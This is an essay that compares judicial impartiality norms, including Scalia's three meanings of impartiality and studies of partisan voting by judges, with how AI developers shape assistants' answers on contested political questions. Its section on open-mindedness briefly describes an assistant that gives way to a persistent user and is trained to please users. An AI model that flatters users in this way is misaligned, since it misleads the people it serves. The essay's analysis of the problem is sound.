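# What judicial neutrality norms can teach about how AI assistants handle contested political questions

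## Judges, AI assistants and the rules written for each

Judges hold moral and political views, like everyone else. Judicial neutrality norms are the rules and customs that stop those views from deciding cases and limit what judges may say in public. Companies that make AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have a similar problem. People ask these assistants about abortion, immigration and elections, and the answers can show a leaning, meaning a measurable tendency towards one political side, whether or not it amounts to an opinion. The companies have begun to write rules about this. American lawyers and judges have had written rules since at least 1924 and have learned to distinguish several different things that are all called "neutral".

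### What a judge does

A judge settles disputes that the people involved cannot settle themselves. The preamble to Texas's *Code of Judicial Conduct* describes the judge as "an arbiter of facts and law for the resolution of disputes", which covers two separate jobs. Finding the facts means working out what happened, such as whether the driver was speeding or whether the doctor performed the operation. Applying the law means working out what follows from those facts under rules made by somebody else, usually a legislature or a higher court.

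Judges and AI assistants both work under rules of procedure. The Minnesota Courts' *2007 ABA Model Code vs. Minn. Code of Judicial Conduct* compares the American Bar Association's model rules for judges with an older state code. Under the model rules, everyone with a legal interest in a case has a right to be heard, in person or through a lawyer. The judge may consider only the evidence that the parties present and facts that a court may properly take as known, and may not look for more, online or elsewhere. An explanatory comment in the Wyoming Commission on Judicial Conduct and Ethics' *Wyoming Code of Judicial Conduct* (2009) acknowledges that each judge brings "a unique background and personal philosophy" to the job, but states that the judge must apply the law whether or not he or she approves of it.

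A judge must also reach a decision and, as a rule, explain it. The European Court of Human Rights, in its 2024 guide to the right to a fair trial, treats a ruling on the dispute as part of that right, and its cases on tied votes show how much the reasons matter. In a Cypriot case, an appeal failed because the vote was tied. The European court found no breach, because the opinions the judges had expressed during the vote made the grounds clear. Albania's constitutional court also tied, but gave only the result. The applicants had complained only that the lower courts had not reasoned their judgments properly, and the European court refused to assume that the constitutional court had implicitly endorsed those judgments.

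When judges give reasons, their decisions are easier to appeal, and appeals are the usual way to correct a judge's mistakes. The *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. Introductory Note* quotes the legal scholar Charles Geyh, who argues that higher courts should reverse honest errors, but that punishing a judge for them would threaten the judge's freedom to decide. Geyh reserves discipline for errors so gross or so frequent that they suggest bad faith or incompetence.

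### Codes of judicial conduct

A code of judicial conduct sets written standards for how judges should behave, in and out of court. It does not cover whether their rulings are correct, which is a matter for the appeal courts.

The main American text is the Model Code of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' association. Gray (2003), in *The American Bar Association Model Code of Judicial Conduct*, explained that it binds no judge until the judge's own jurisdiction adopts it. Gray counted 49 states, the District of Columbia and the federal judiciary with codes based on the association's 1972 or 1990 versions; Montana still had rules based on the canons of 1924. The association revised its text again in 2007, and at least 37 jurisdictions have since approved revised codes of their own, according to its *Jurisdictional Adoption of Revised Model Code of Judicial Conduct*.

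The parts of these codes differ in force. Wyoming's, which follows the Model Code, has four broad Canons, numbered Rules under each Canon, and Comments that explain the Rules. A disciplinary body can punish a judge only for breaking a Rule, and even then it weighs how serious the breach was, whether it was part of a pattern and what harm it did. Comments add no duties, which matters to anyone borrowing from a code because some of the most quotable sentences about judges' private views, including the one on "personal philosophy", come from Comments. The drafters also warned against reading the Rules in a way that intrudes on a judge's independence in deciding cases.

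The usual international reference is the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2002). The group, made up largely of chief justices from Africa and Asia, first met in Vienna in 2000 and drew on some thirty existing codes and declarations, including the American one. Because most members came from common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, the group sent the draft to judges from continental Europe, and chief justices meeting in The Hague then revised it. The Principles name six values: independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. No disciplinary body enforces them. Some states have adopted them and others, according to the Judicial Integrity Group's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct*, have modelled their own principles on them.

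The European Court of Human Rights develops its standards differently, by deciding complaints against states. Some complaints come from litigants who say that a judge was biased, which would breach their right to an impartial tribunal. Others come from judges whom their states have punished for speaking out. In December 2025 the court ruled by ten votes to seven for a Romanian judge, Danileţ, whom the authorities had disciplined over two Facebook posts. McGonagle (2026) reports in *Grand Chamber consolidates principles on freedom of expression of judges* that the seven dissenters accepted the majority's criteria for assessing such speech and disagreed only about how to apply them. Written standards evidently narrow disagreement about what a judge may say but do not end it.

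### How a developer shapes an assistant

An AI assistant runs on a language model, software that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Without further training, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. The developer, the company that makes the model, then trains it to behave like a helpful conversational partner. At this stage, someone has to decide how it should respond to a question about gun control. Developers have three main ways to settle this.

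One is a model specification, a published document on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the best-known example, first published in 2024. OpenAI wrote the specification mainly for people to read and argue over, and its staff aim to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what current models do. The specification ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. A small set of hard rules, mostly about serious harm, applies whatever a business or user asks. Most of the other rules, including the one on objectivity, are defaults that an explicit instruction can override.

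A specification has no effect until a model is trained to follow it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes one way to do this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company writes character traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to move its answers closer to those traits. One trait, in paraphrase, is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Anthropic has trained models on traits like this since early 2024 and calls the process experimental.

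The third method is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. It is the quickest of the three to change, since a company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic uses the system prompt on its own website to ask the model to be even-handed, which means helping with requests from opposing political sides in equal depth and with equal quality. In the company's experience, the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

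A written rule for an AI assistant is evidence of what the company wants, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will comply. The same is true of rules for judges. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its specification. Training may lag behind the latest text or teach something nobody intended, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

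The people who write these rules work for the companies. At OpenAI any employee may propose a change to the specification, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version, with some changes prompted by public criticism. Judges write many of their own rules too; the Bangalore Principles came from chief justices and give each country's judiciary the main responsibility for standards of conduct. But judges who draft a code will have to live under it, and they cannot waive it for a particular courtroom. A developer can let its customers do something close to that. Anthropic's even-handedness standards describe its own platforms, and businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface may set it up to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy. The same model may therefore be carefully balanced on one website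 and openly partisan on another. (Pressure on these rules from governments and from the companies' own interests is a subject in itself.)

### Contested political questions

A contested political question is one of public policy or values on which informed people disagree and which evidence alone does not settle. For example, two people can agree on every medical fact about abortion and still disagree about whether the law should permit it, because they give different weight to a woman's freedom and to the moral standing of the fetus. Similarly, research on how many deaths a gun restriction prevents may narrow the dispute over it, but someone who regards owning a gun as a basic right can accept the research and still reject the restriction.

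A question does not belong in this class just because it is politically divisive. Parties in some countries disagree about whether human activity is warming the climate, but the evidence shows that it is.

Whether immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers is harder to classify. It is a factual question that evidence could in principle settle, but the answer depends on which workers one looks at and over how long, economists interpret the data differently, and many listeners will take any reply as a stand on immigration itself. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", which would include the wage question on empirical grounds alone. The definition above is narrower. It only just excludes the wage question, and it includes the question that usually follows, whether a country should admit fewer immigrants. The narrower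 definition seems better for present purposes because it separates uncertainty about facts from disagreement about values. An assistant can report what is known about wages and how uncertain it is, but evidence alone can't settle how many people a country ought to admit.

### When a judicial distinction carries over

Two distinctions in judicial ethics look useful for questions of this kind. One is between being impartial and having no views. In a training exercise from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2023), trainees consider whether a judge who was once an elected politician known for radical views on abortion should hear the trial of a doctor accused of performing illegal abortions. The assigned reading covers both why an opinion may not amount to bias and how impartiality is perceived, two considerations that favor different answers. Nothing in the exercise assumes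 that the judge can stop having these views. What "impartial" requires of such a judge depends on which of its three meanings is meant.

The other distinction is between holding an opinion and expressing it in public. Under the Bangalore Principles, judges have the same freedoms of belief and expression as other citizens, but must conduct themselves in a way that protects the impartiality of the judiciary. Similarly, one of the traits on which Anthropic has trained Claude describes a Claude that is generally happy to offer opinions but withholds them on subjects such as abortion and immigration.

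However similar the rules look, a rule for judges carries over to AI assistants only if the reason behind it still holds. Copying the wording can go badly wrong, as the ban on judges investigating facts for themselves shows. The ban protects the parties, who cannot answer evidence they have never seen. The same rule requires a judge who receives an improper private message about the substance of a case to tell both sides and let them respond. When a person asks an assistant about gun control, there is no opposing party to protect, so considering "only the evidence presented" would leave both the assistant and the user worse informed.

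The rule against being swayed by public clamour applies better to AI assistants. According to the Comment in the Model Code, the rule exists so that judges decide by law and facts, regardless of who is popular. That reason applies fully when a user asks an assistant a factual question with an unwelcome answer. It applies less well to contested political questions, where a view's popularity is a fair reason to describe it with care.

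A larger difference is that judges have law to apply when they set aside their personal opinions. For a judge deciding a case about abortion, the law already contains someone else's answer to the question of values. An assistant has no statute that settles whether abortion is wrong. It can follow its developer's rules about how to reply, but those rules leave the question itself open. OpenAI compares its specification to a constitution with case law around it. The comparison fits how the document grows and how people interpret it, but the specification does not give the model a law to apply to the merits of a political dispute.

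Errors by judges and AI assistants are also corrected differently. Geyh distinguishes honest mistakes from misconduct, which depends on a higher court that can reverse the mistake without punishing the judge. A user who receives a slanted answer can complain or ask again, but has no court of appeal. When OpenAI finds that training has caused a model to depart from the specification, it treats the departure as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the document. Such a correction affects far more than the conversation in which the fault appeared. Any judicial rule that relies on appeal to catch errors will therefore need a substitute for appeal before it can work for an assistant.

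People ask assistants to do more than judge. Anthropic's test of political bias included prompts asking the model to evaluate the evidence for a claim, say whether it would support a policy, write a persuasive essay and tell a funny story. Weighing evidence resembles what a judge does in court. Stating its own position is more like a judge answering a reporter's question at a public event. Writing a persuasive essay is an advocate's job, and a code written for judges offers little guidance on it.

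## Three meanings of impartiality

For decades, the codes governing American judges required impartiality without defining it. The American Bar Association did not add a definition to its model code until 2003. A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had distinguished three possible meanings of the word in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), a case that began with an election leaflet.

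### Wersal's campaign

Minnesota has provided for elected judges since it became a state in 1858. From 1974, its code of judicial conduct barred candidates for judgeships, including sitting judges, from announcing their "views on disputed legal or political issues". A judge who broke this rule, known as the announce clause, risked removal from office, and a lawyer running for a judgeship who broke it risked disbarment. Nine states had such a rule, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White*.

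Gregory Wersal, a lawyer, ran for the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1996 and handed out literature criticizing the court's decisions on crime, welfare and abortion. One decision had kept unrecorded confessions out of evidence, and Wersal asked voters whether confessed criminals should go free because the court did not trust the police. The board that disciplines lawyers dismissed an ethics complaint against him and doubted that the clause was constitutional, but Wersal feared further complaints and left the race. When he ran again in 1998, he asked the board whether it would enforce the clause, and it replied that it could not say without a list of the statements he wanted to make. Wersal sued, and the state's Republican Party joined him, arguing that it could not decide whether to support a candidate who could not tell it his views.

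The justices disagreed about how much the clause forbade. Lower courts had narrowed it so that candidates could criticise past decisions, describe their judicial philosophy in general terms and discuss issues unlikely to come before them. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, thought this left candidates little to say, because almost any political issue can reach a state court and any candidate can claim to be a "strict constructionist" if not asked to discuss a real case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought candidates could still say a good deal. On her reading, a candidate could call drunk drivers a threat to everyone's safety but could not say that all of them should get the maximum sentence.

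The clause restricted speech about candidates for office on the basis of its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, a very demanding test in American constitutional law. Minnesota had to prove that the clause served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than that interest required. The state's stated interest was the impartiality of its judges and the appearance of impartiality. Scalia complained that neither the lower court, the lawyers, nor the drafters of the codes had defined the term. He supplied three definitions and tested the clause against each, and the Court struck it down by five votes to four.

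### Scalia's definitions

Party impartiality, which Scalia called the root meaning, is the absence of bias for or against either side in a dispute. A judge with this kind of impartiality applies the law to one party as he would to any other. He lacks it if he earns money from convictions or hears the case of someone who previously won a case against him. Scalia thought the announce clause barely touched this kind of bias, because it restricted speech about issues rather than people. Suppose a candidate declares that a certain kind of police search is lawful, wins the election, and then hears a case about such a search. The defendant will probably lose, but Scalia saw no favoritism in that because any other defendant who made the same argument would lose too.

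Lack of preconception means having no prior view on the issue itself. Scalia accepted that the clause might promote it, but denied that the state had a compelling interest in promoting it. He reasoned that judges without views on the law are almost impossible to find, and that Minnesota's constitution rules them out by requiring judges to be "learned in the law". The state also could not have a compelling interest in making judges appear to have no views, he argued, since that would be a pretence.

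Scalia took much of this from William Rehnquist's memorandum in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case about domestic government surveillance. Rehnquist had spoken publicly about the legality of surveillance while he worked at the Justice Department, and the people suing the government asked him to withdraw, but he refused. He wrote that most justices join the Court in middle age, and that it would be extraordinary if they had never given an opinion on a constitutional question. Proof that a new justice's mind was a blank slate on such questions, he argued, would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias".

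Rehnquist supported this with the records of earlier justices. As a senator, Hugo Black was a main author of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and he later sat in the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter helped draft a law on labor disputes as a professor and then wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on its scope. Robert Jackson decided a legal question as Attorney General, then faced the same question as a justice and decided it the other way. Jackson is the most useful example because his change of mind shows that a public commitment need not be permanent.

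Rehnquist conceded that fair-minded judges might disagree with his decision to stay on *Laird*. The case was part of the reason Congress changed the law on recusal in 1974, according to *Actors in the Judicial Process*. The Federalist Society traces one provision of the law to *Laird*. It disqualifies judges who, in an earlier government job, worked on the case before them or gave an opinion on its merits, and the parties cannot waive it. Judges who only hold views about the law may still hear a case, so the change did not affect the part of Rehnquist's argument that Scalia relied on.

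Open-mindedness, the last of Scalia's meanings, allows a judge to have preconceptions but requires a willingness to be argued out of them. It gives each litigant some chance of winning a legal point, though not an equal chance. Minnesota argued that a judge who had announced a view in a campaign would feel pressure to stick to it. Scalia replied that judges often commit themselves to legal views in earlier rulings, books and lectures, and that Minnesota encouraged the lectures. Under Minnesota's rule, a lawyer could say that a legislature may constitutionally prohibit same-sex marriage on the day before becoming a candidate, and again after winning, but not during the campaign. Scalia did not believe that the rule was designed to protect open-mindedness. He left undecided whether a state has a compelling interest in open-mindedness, so *White* does not show that it is unimportant.

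### The dissents

Justice John Paul Stevens thought the clause served impartiality even in the narrow sense of fairness between parties. A candidate who boasts of an unbroken record of affirming rape convictions implies a bias towards prosecutors and against a whole class of defendants. Scalia conceded that some of the forbidden speech implied such a bias, but the clause also prohibited a great deal of speech that did not.

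Stevens agreed that judges may hold prior views on legal issues. He wrote that opinions a lawyer formed earlier in life are not disqualifying, because every good judge knows the difference between the law and a personal point of view, and judges routinely enforce rules they think unwise. But he disagreed with Scalia about what makes a judge open-minded. Scalia had in effect counted judges' commitments and found that campaign statements were a tiny share of them. Stevens thought the count was irrelevant, and that what mattered was whether a judge can reconsider a view after hearing both sides and apply the law even when it contradicts that view. A lawyer who publishes an article in favor of harsher penalties for polluters can still do both, but a candidate who asks for votes because all polluters deserve harsher penalties is offering a closed mind as a reason to be elected.

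Ginsburg went further, because she thought Scalia's list was incomplete. The Court had already held that a judge may not have a personal stake in the outcome, and that this can be a different fault from bias against a party. She cited an Alabama Supreme Court justice who wrote a ruling on a legal point that raised the value of his own pending lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court threw the ruling out, even though he might have ruled the same way whoever the parties were, which would satisfy Scalia's root meaning. Ginsburg argued that an elected judge who has announced a position has a similar stake, since her salary may depend on sticking to it. She also argued that banning explicit pledges was not enough, because a candidate can easily convey the same commitment without using the word "promise".

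Scalia answered that elected judges risk their jobs with every unpopular ruling, whether or not they have announced a view, so Ginsburg's reasoning would rule out judicial elections altogether. This defends Wersal well but gives less support to the list of definitions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with Scalia, described an impartial judge as one free from any personal stake in the outcome, and worried that elections make this difficult. She quoted a former California justice who compared ignoring the political consequences of a visible decision to ignoring "a crocodile in your bathtub".

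### What the American Bar Association adopted

After *White*, the American Bar Association revised its rules on candidates' speech, as the ABA Journal's *Revising the Rules* reported. In August 2003, it also amended its *Model Code of Judicial Conduct* (1990) to define impartiality as the absence of bias or prejudice for or against "particular parties or classes of parties", together with an open mind on issues that may come before the judge. The 2007 revision kept this definition.

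The definition includes party impartiality and open-mindedness but not lack of preconception. The words "classes of parties" also cover Stevens's example of a candidate proud of never having sided with a rape defendant. Minnesota, which lost the case, now has an almost identical definition in its *Code of Judicial Conduct*.

Rule 2.2 applies the definition. The version printed in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Impartiality and fairness* requires a judge to uphold and apply the law and perform all judicial duties "fairly and impartially". One of the American Bar Association's comments on the rule is the one on each judge's "personal philosophy", and another requires a judge to be "objective and open-minded". A third permits reasonable accommodations for people who appear without a lawyer, so that they too get a fair hearing. Nebraska adds a warning against unreasonable demands for help that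 would give such a person an unfair advantage. Treating the parties fairly can therefore mean treating them differently. For example, a judge may explain a procedure only to the litigant who doesn't understand it.

### Who the parties are

An assistant has no plaintiff or defendant in front of it. For party impartiality to apply, something has to take their place, either users with different politics or the political positions themselves.

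If the parties are the users, the assistant must give a conservative and a progressive who ask the same question the same quality of answer. An assistant would violate this requirement if it guessed users' politics from a few phrases and explained a welfare program patiently to one person and curtly to another. But it could easily meet the requirement by giving everyone the same one-sided account of gun control, since it would treat no user worse than any other. Similarly, in Scalia's example, a judge with a fixed view on an issue rules against everyone who takes the other side and still counts as impartial between the parties.

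The judge in that example at least has law to apply, which an assistant explaining gun control does not.

If the parties are instead the positions, the assistant must apply the same standards of evidence, charity and effort to the case for a gun restriction and the case against it. This standard rules out one-sided accounts, but not answers tailored to each user's views. An assistant could tell every supporter of gun control that the arguments favor control, and every opponent that they favor gun rights. The two positions would be treated equally across all its conversations, but supporters and opponents would get different answers to the same question.

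Neither reading is enough alone, so an assistant needs both. The phrase "classes of parties" can connect them, since the people who hold a political position are a class. An assistant that demands better evidence for conservative claims than for progressive ones disadvantages conservatives as a group, even if it never considers who the user is.

### Two essays on taxing the wealthy

Two users might ask an AI assistant for persuasive essays about raising taxes on the wealthy. One wants an essay in favor and falsely claims in the request that the richest 1 percent of Americans pay no federal income tax. The other wants an essay against and falsely claims that half of America's millionaires emigrated after the last tax rise.

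The assistant can apply one standard to both requests. In the essay, it argues the case as strongly as the facts allow. It leaves out the false claim, tells the user why, and looks for true evidence for the same point.

The results may still be quite different. If the first user's whole argument was that the rich pay nothing and ought to start, removing the false claim leaves the essay without a main argument. The assistant then has to rebuild it around something else, such as the concentration of wealth or the public services the money would fund, and explain why. If the second user argued mainly that people are entitled to keep what they earn, and gave the emigrating millionaires one sentence, the assistant can write that essay almost as requested. The first user could reasonably suspect the assistant of being harder on the left, and the difference in length between the two corrections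 would lend the suspicion some support.

The assistant has still treated both sides alike. If the essay against taxes had depended on its false claim, the assistant would have rebuilt that essay instead. To make the outcomes equal, it would have to leave the first user's false claim in place or pad the second user's correction until it was as long as the first user's, and either would be worse.

The assistant would be applying unequal standards if it corrected one user's claim but not the other's, or called one claim a lie and the other an approximation. The same would be true if it attached a paragraph of counterarguments to only one of the essays, or searched hard for replacement evidence on one side and gave up quickly on the other. Unequal searching is probably the hardest of these to notice. In the example, the help was even-handed, although one essay needed far more rewriting than the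 other.

Outcomes still count as evidence. If essays on one side were weaker across thousands of such pairs, either users on that side were supplying more false claims or the assistant was judging their claims more strictly. Developers can run paired prompts to find out which.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in a 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, including one to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and one not to lie. Together, these rules fit this treatment of the two essays fairly well, though it is debatable whether a model lies when it repeats a user's false number in an essay the user will sign.

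### Whether an assistant needs a blank slate

The association's definition suggests that assistants should need party impartiality and open-mindedness, but not lack of preconception. Scalia had two reasons for dismissing lack of preconception as a requirement, and they don't apply equally well to assistants.

His claim that it is impossible applies well to language models. A model learns from text written by people with opinions, and it is hard to see how it could do so without picking up some of their habits of emphasis. Researchers have measured political leanings in many models.

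His claim that a lack of preconceptions is undesirable also applies to AI assistants on questions of fact. An assistant with no prior view on whether vaccines cause autism would be useless to a worried parent. The argument is much weaker for questions of value. Minnesota requires judges to be learned in the law, and people who know a lot of law will have opinions about it. But an assistant doesn't seem to need a leaning on abortion to give users what they need. It could, at least in principle, know the medical facts, the laws of many countries and the best arguments on every side without favoring one of them.

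Scalia was also answering the narrower question of whether a state may silence candidates to get judges without preconceptions. A developer that tries to reduce a model's leaning silences no candidate and does not have to satisfy strict scrutiny. It can also retrain the model, whereas Minnesota could stop Wersal from announcing his views but had no way to remove them.

An assistant shouldn't have to be free of all preconceptions to be accepted as fair, but on contested political questions a smaller leaning is better than a larger one, and developers can reasonably try to reduce it. However, a model that has learned to avoid leaning may become vague about settled facts whenever they are more welcome to one side, and Rehnquist's remark about lack of qualification would then apply to it.

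A critic might reply that judges' preconceptions are tolerable because people can inspect them, while nobody chose or has examined the ones a model starts with. This is partly right, since everyone who argued a labor case before Frankfurter could read his book on the subject and prepare. But Rehnquist admitted that whether a justice's opinions are widely known may depend on "happenstance". A lawyer who comes to the Court from private practice may never have expressed any in public.

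Stevens's reason for trusting judges is harder to extend to models. He relied on the judge's awareness of where the law ends and a personal view begins. A model can produce a slanted answer with no sign that it is slanted, and its reports about its own leanings may be wrong. But developers can examine a model far more thoroughly than anyone could examine a judge. They can put the same question to it a thousand times, changing only the user's apparent politics, without harming any litigants. The critic's point is a good reason to run these tests before release, though it does not justify demanding a blank slate. The testers will also have their own preconceptions about where the political middle is.

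### Open-mindedness with only one side present

An open-minded assistant, like an open-minded judge, can be persuaded. If a user points out that its summary of the case against immigration left out the strongest argument, it should add the argument. If a user produces better data on wages, it should revise its claims about them. This applies even to a reticent assistant that never states a view on whether a country should admit fewer immigrants, because it can still get facts wrong or describe a position unfairly.

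Staying open-minded is harder for an assistant than for a judge because only one side is in the conversation. A comment in the North Dakota Courts' *Canon 2* describes the right to be heard as "an essential component" of an impartial system, and Stevens tied open-mindedness to hearing both sides argue. A judge who is tempted by a clever argument will soon hear the other side's reply. An assistant hears only from its user, who may grow more annoyed as the conversation goes on, and if it yields a little each time, it is flattering the user rather than keeping an open mind.

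*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes an October 2025 paper in which OpenAI set out to stop ChatGPT from amplifying users' emotional political language, acting as if it had political opinions and covering contested topics one-sidedly. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining "bias", much as Scalia complained that Minnesota had not defined "impartiality". The lack of a definition matters because the three faults are different. One-sided coverage is a failure of impartiality between positions. Amplifying a user's anger is flattery, which an assistant could offer everyone equally. An assistant can also act as if it had political opinions without being unfair to anybody.

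Party impartiality alone does not rule out flattery. Two users on opposite sides of the tax question could each insist until the assistant agreed with them, and it would have treated them identically. Whether a change of answer reflects persuasion or flattery depends on what caused it. If a user offers a new fact or an argument that the assistant had overlooked, it should change its answer, and the same fact or argument should have the same effect when an opponent offers it. If the user only repeats the claim more forcefully, the answer should not change. Since nobody else is there to reply, the assistant also has to supply the other side's best response before it agrees, a task that a judge can usually leave to the opposing lawyer.

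Even so, an assistant that follows this procedure may be under pressure to give way too easily. Ginsburg and O'Connor worried about judges who know the public can vote them out. If a developer's training rewards answers that users like, the model is under similar pressure to please users in every conversation.

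## Whether judges keep their politics out of their rulings

Stevens trusted good judges to distinguish the law from their own opinions. Researchers have two ways of testing whether that trust is justified. Some compare how judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents vote in real cases. Others give judges invented cases and change a politically charged detail that should not affect the ruling.

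### Votes in the federal courts of appeals

Most of the American evidence comes from the federal courts of appeals (circuit courts), which sit between the federal trial courts and the U.S. Supreme Court. A panel of three judges, assigned more or less at random, hears almost every case. Over many cases, Democratic and Republican appointees therefore hear a similar mix, so a lasting difference in how they vote is unlikely to come from the cases themselves. The appointing president's party is a crude measure of a judge's politics, but it is easy to observe.

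The usual starting point is *Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues, a book that followed an article on the same question. For the article, *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, mostly in areas where they expected the parties to disagree. They classed each vote as liberal or conservative according to which side it favored. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. The gap varied greatly by area of law:

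| Area of law (and the vote classed as liberal) | Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action (uphold the program) | 48% | 74% |
| Death penalty (for the defendant) | 20% | 42% |
| Abortion (pro-choice) | 49% | 70% |
| Environmental rules (against industry) | 46% | 64% |
| Sex discrimination (for the plaintiff) | 35% | 51% |
| Criminal appeals (for the defendant) | 33% | 36% |
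| Limits on Congress's power over commerce (uphold the law) | 95% | 99% |
| Government taking of private property (find no taking) | 23% | 20% |

In the last three areas, Sunstein and colleagues found no real partisan gap. The commerce cases left little room for one, since almost every judge voted to uphold the federal law. The lack of a gap is more surprising in criminal appeals and property cases, because politicians argue about both subjects.

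Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, used a far larger sample of about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the unpublished decisions that most earlier researchers had left out. Cohen's 2024 working paper gives detailed figures for the roughly 550,000 of these cases in which one party looked weaker than the other, such as a prisoner suing prison officials or an individual suing a company. After adjustment for factors including the court, the year and the type of appeal, the weaker party got a favorable result 13 percent of the time from panels of three Republican appointees and 20 percent of the time from panels of three Democratic appointees.

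Cohen correctly describes this as an increase of 53 percent, but the weaker party still lost four times out of five before the friendlier panel. The difference was largest in immigration cases, where the rate rose from 7 percent to about 19. In civil cases, the proportional increase was about as large on ordinary subjects as on politically charged ones. Even when the parties seemed equally strong, panels with more Democratic appointees were more willing to overturn the lower court.

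Cohen also found a gap in criminal appeals, where Sunstein and colleagues had found none. The share of rulings favoring defendants rose from about 10 percent to 15. Sunstein and colleagues had only 1,176 criminal cases, from three of the twelve regional circuits, and a sample that small could easily miss a five-point difference. Cohen had about 200,000, so criminal appeals probably do not belong on the list of areas without a gap. Cohen sorted cases mainly by the kinds of parties involved, so the earlier results on property and commerce still hold for now.

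### What the votes cannot show

A partisan gap shows that it matters which judges hear a case, but not why. Cohen suggests three reasons Democratic appointees might side with weaker parties more often. They may read the law differently, for example as giving prisoners broader rights. They may think the legal process puts weaker parties at a disadvantage, and so look harder for mistakes in the lower court's decision. Or they may feel more sympathy for the weaker parties.

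These explanations have very different implications for impartiality. The American Bar Association's definition allows a judge to have views about the law, such as reading a statute broadly, if the judge would read it the same way for any litigant. It forbids bias towards a class of parties, so a judge who rules for prisoners out of sympathy violates it. The data don't distinguish between these two judges. It is also unclear which party's appointees are doing something wrong, and Cohen takes no position on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees protect them too little.

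The law often leaves room for judges to use values in interpreting it. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), give the example of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase. Justice William Douglas took it to protect small, independent businesses, while the scholar and judge Robert Bork took it to protect consumers. Both readings were ordinary legal arguments, even though each fitted the politics of the man who made it. Kahan and colleagues contrast this with a judge who decides a case to help a presidential candidate, which no lawyer would defend. Counting which side won does not distinguish that judge from one who reaches the same result through an ordinary legal argument.

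Kahan and colleagues also object that researchers see only the disputes that people choose to litigate. When the law is clear, the side that would lose usually settles or never sues. If judges of both parties would agree about nearly all disputes, studying only the few that reach an appeal will make politics look more important than it is. This is a good objection to broad claims that law is merely politics, but a weaker one to Cohen's central result, because courts assign judges to cases already appealed. The selection of cases can therefore change the size of the gap but can't easily create it.

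Some judges have defended their colleagues by noting that they rarely dissent. Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., argued that unanimous decisions show appointees of both parties agreeing on what the law requires. But in Cohen's data, where about 97 percent of decisions were unanimous, the partisan gap appeared in the unanimous decisions too. A panel of three judges may agree on a result when a different panel would have agreed on the opposite one.

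### Water bottles in the desert

Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the values that judges may draw on under the law from those they must set aside. The participants were 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each took the role of judge in two cases whose outcomes depended on an ambiguous law.

In one case, the defendants had left large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, and the question was whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning center without knowing it was illegal.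 The center gave out free information about birth control and abortion in one version and counseled women on alternatives to abortion in the other. None of these details affected what the laws meant.

Afterwards, participants answered four questions about their values, including whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. Kahan and colleagues calculated that, on average across both cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values, with a margin of error of 6 points. In the water case, 77 percent of people who favored traditional authority and self-reliance found the aid workers in violation, but only 41 percent of people with that outlook found the construction workers in violation. Among people with the opposite outlook, the figures were 52 and 74 percent.

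The estimate for judges was minus 5 points, with a margin of 12, so they showed no sign of the bias. For lawyers it was 2 points, with a margin of 14. Clear majorities of both groups decided that the containers were not litter and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read. Law students were in between, at 12 points, but with a margin of 14 it is hard to say how much they differed from the other groups.

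The judges divided along the same political lines as the public when asked how dangerous climate change and legal marijuana were, but they set their values aside on the legal problems.

This is strong evidence against a large bias. The results were about 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points. But they were less than 3 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 5 points, so the study could have missed a small bias. The judges were also volunteers, recruited mostly at judicial conferences, and none were federal judges. They decided only two hypothetical cases, both about the meaning of a statute.

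The experiment mainly tested for favoritism. It changed who the parties were and kept the legal question fixed, so it measured party impartiality, in Scalia's terms. It did not ask judges to decide what makes a search unreasonable, or any other question on which the law requires them to draw on their own values. An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, suggests that this omission matters. Judges' political views affected whether they thought the death penalty constitutional, but not whether they admitted evidence on how well it deters crime.

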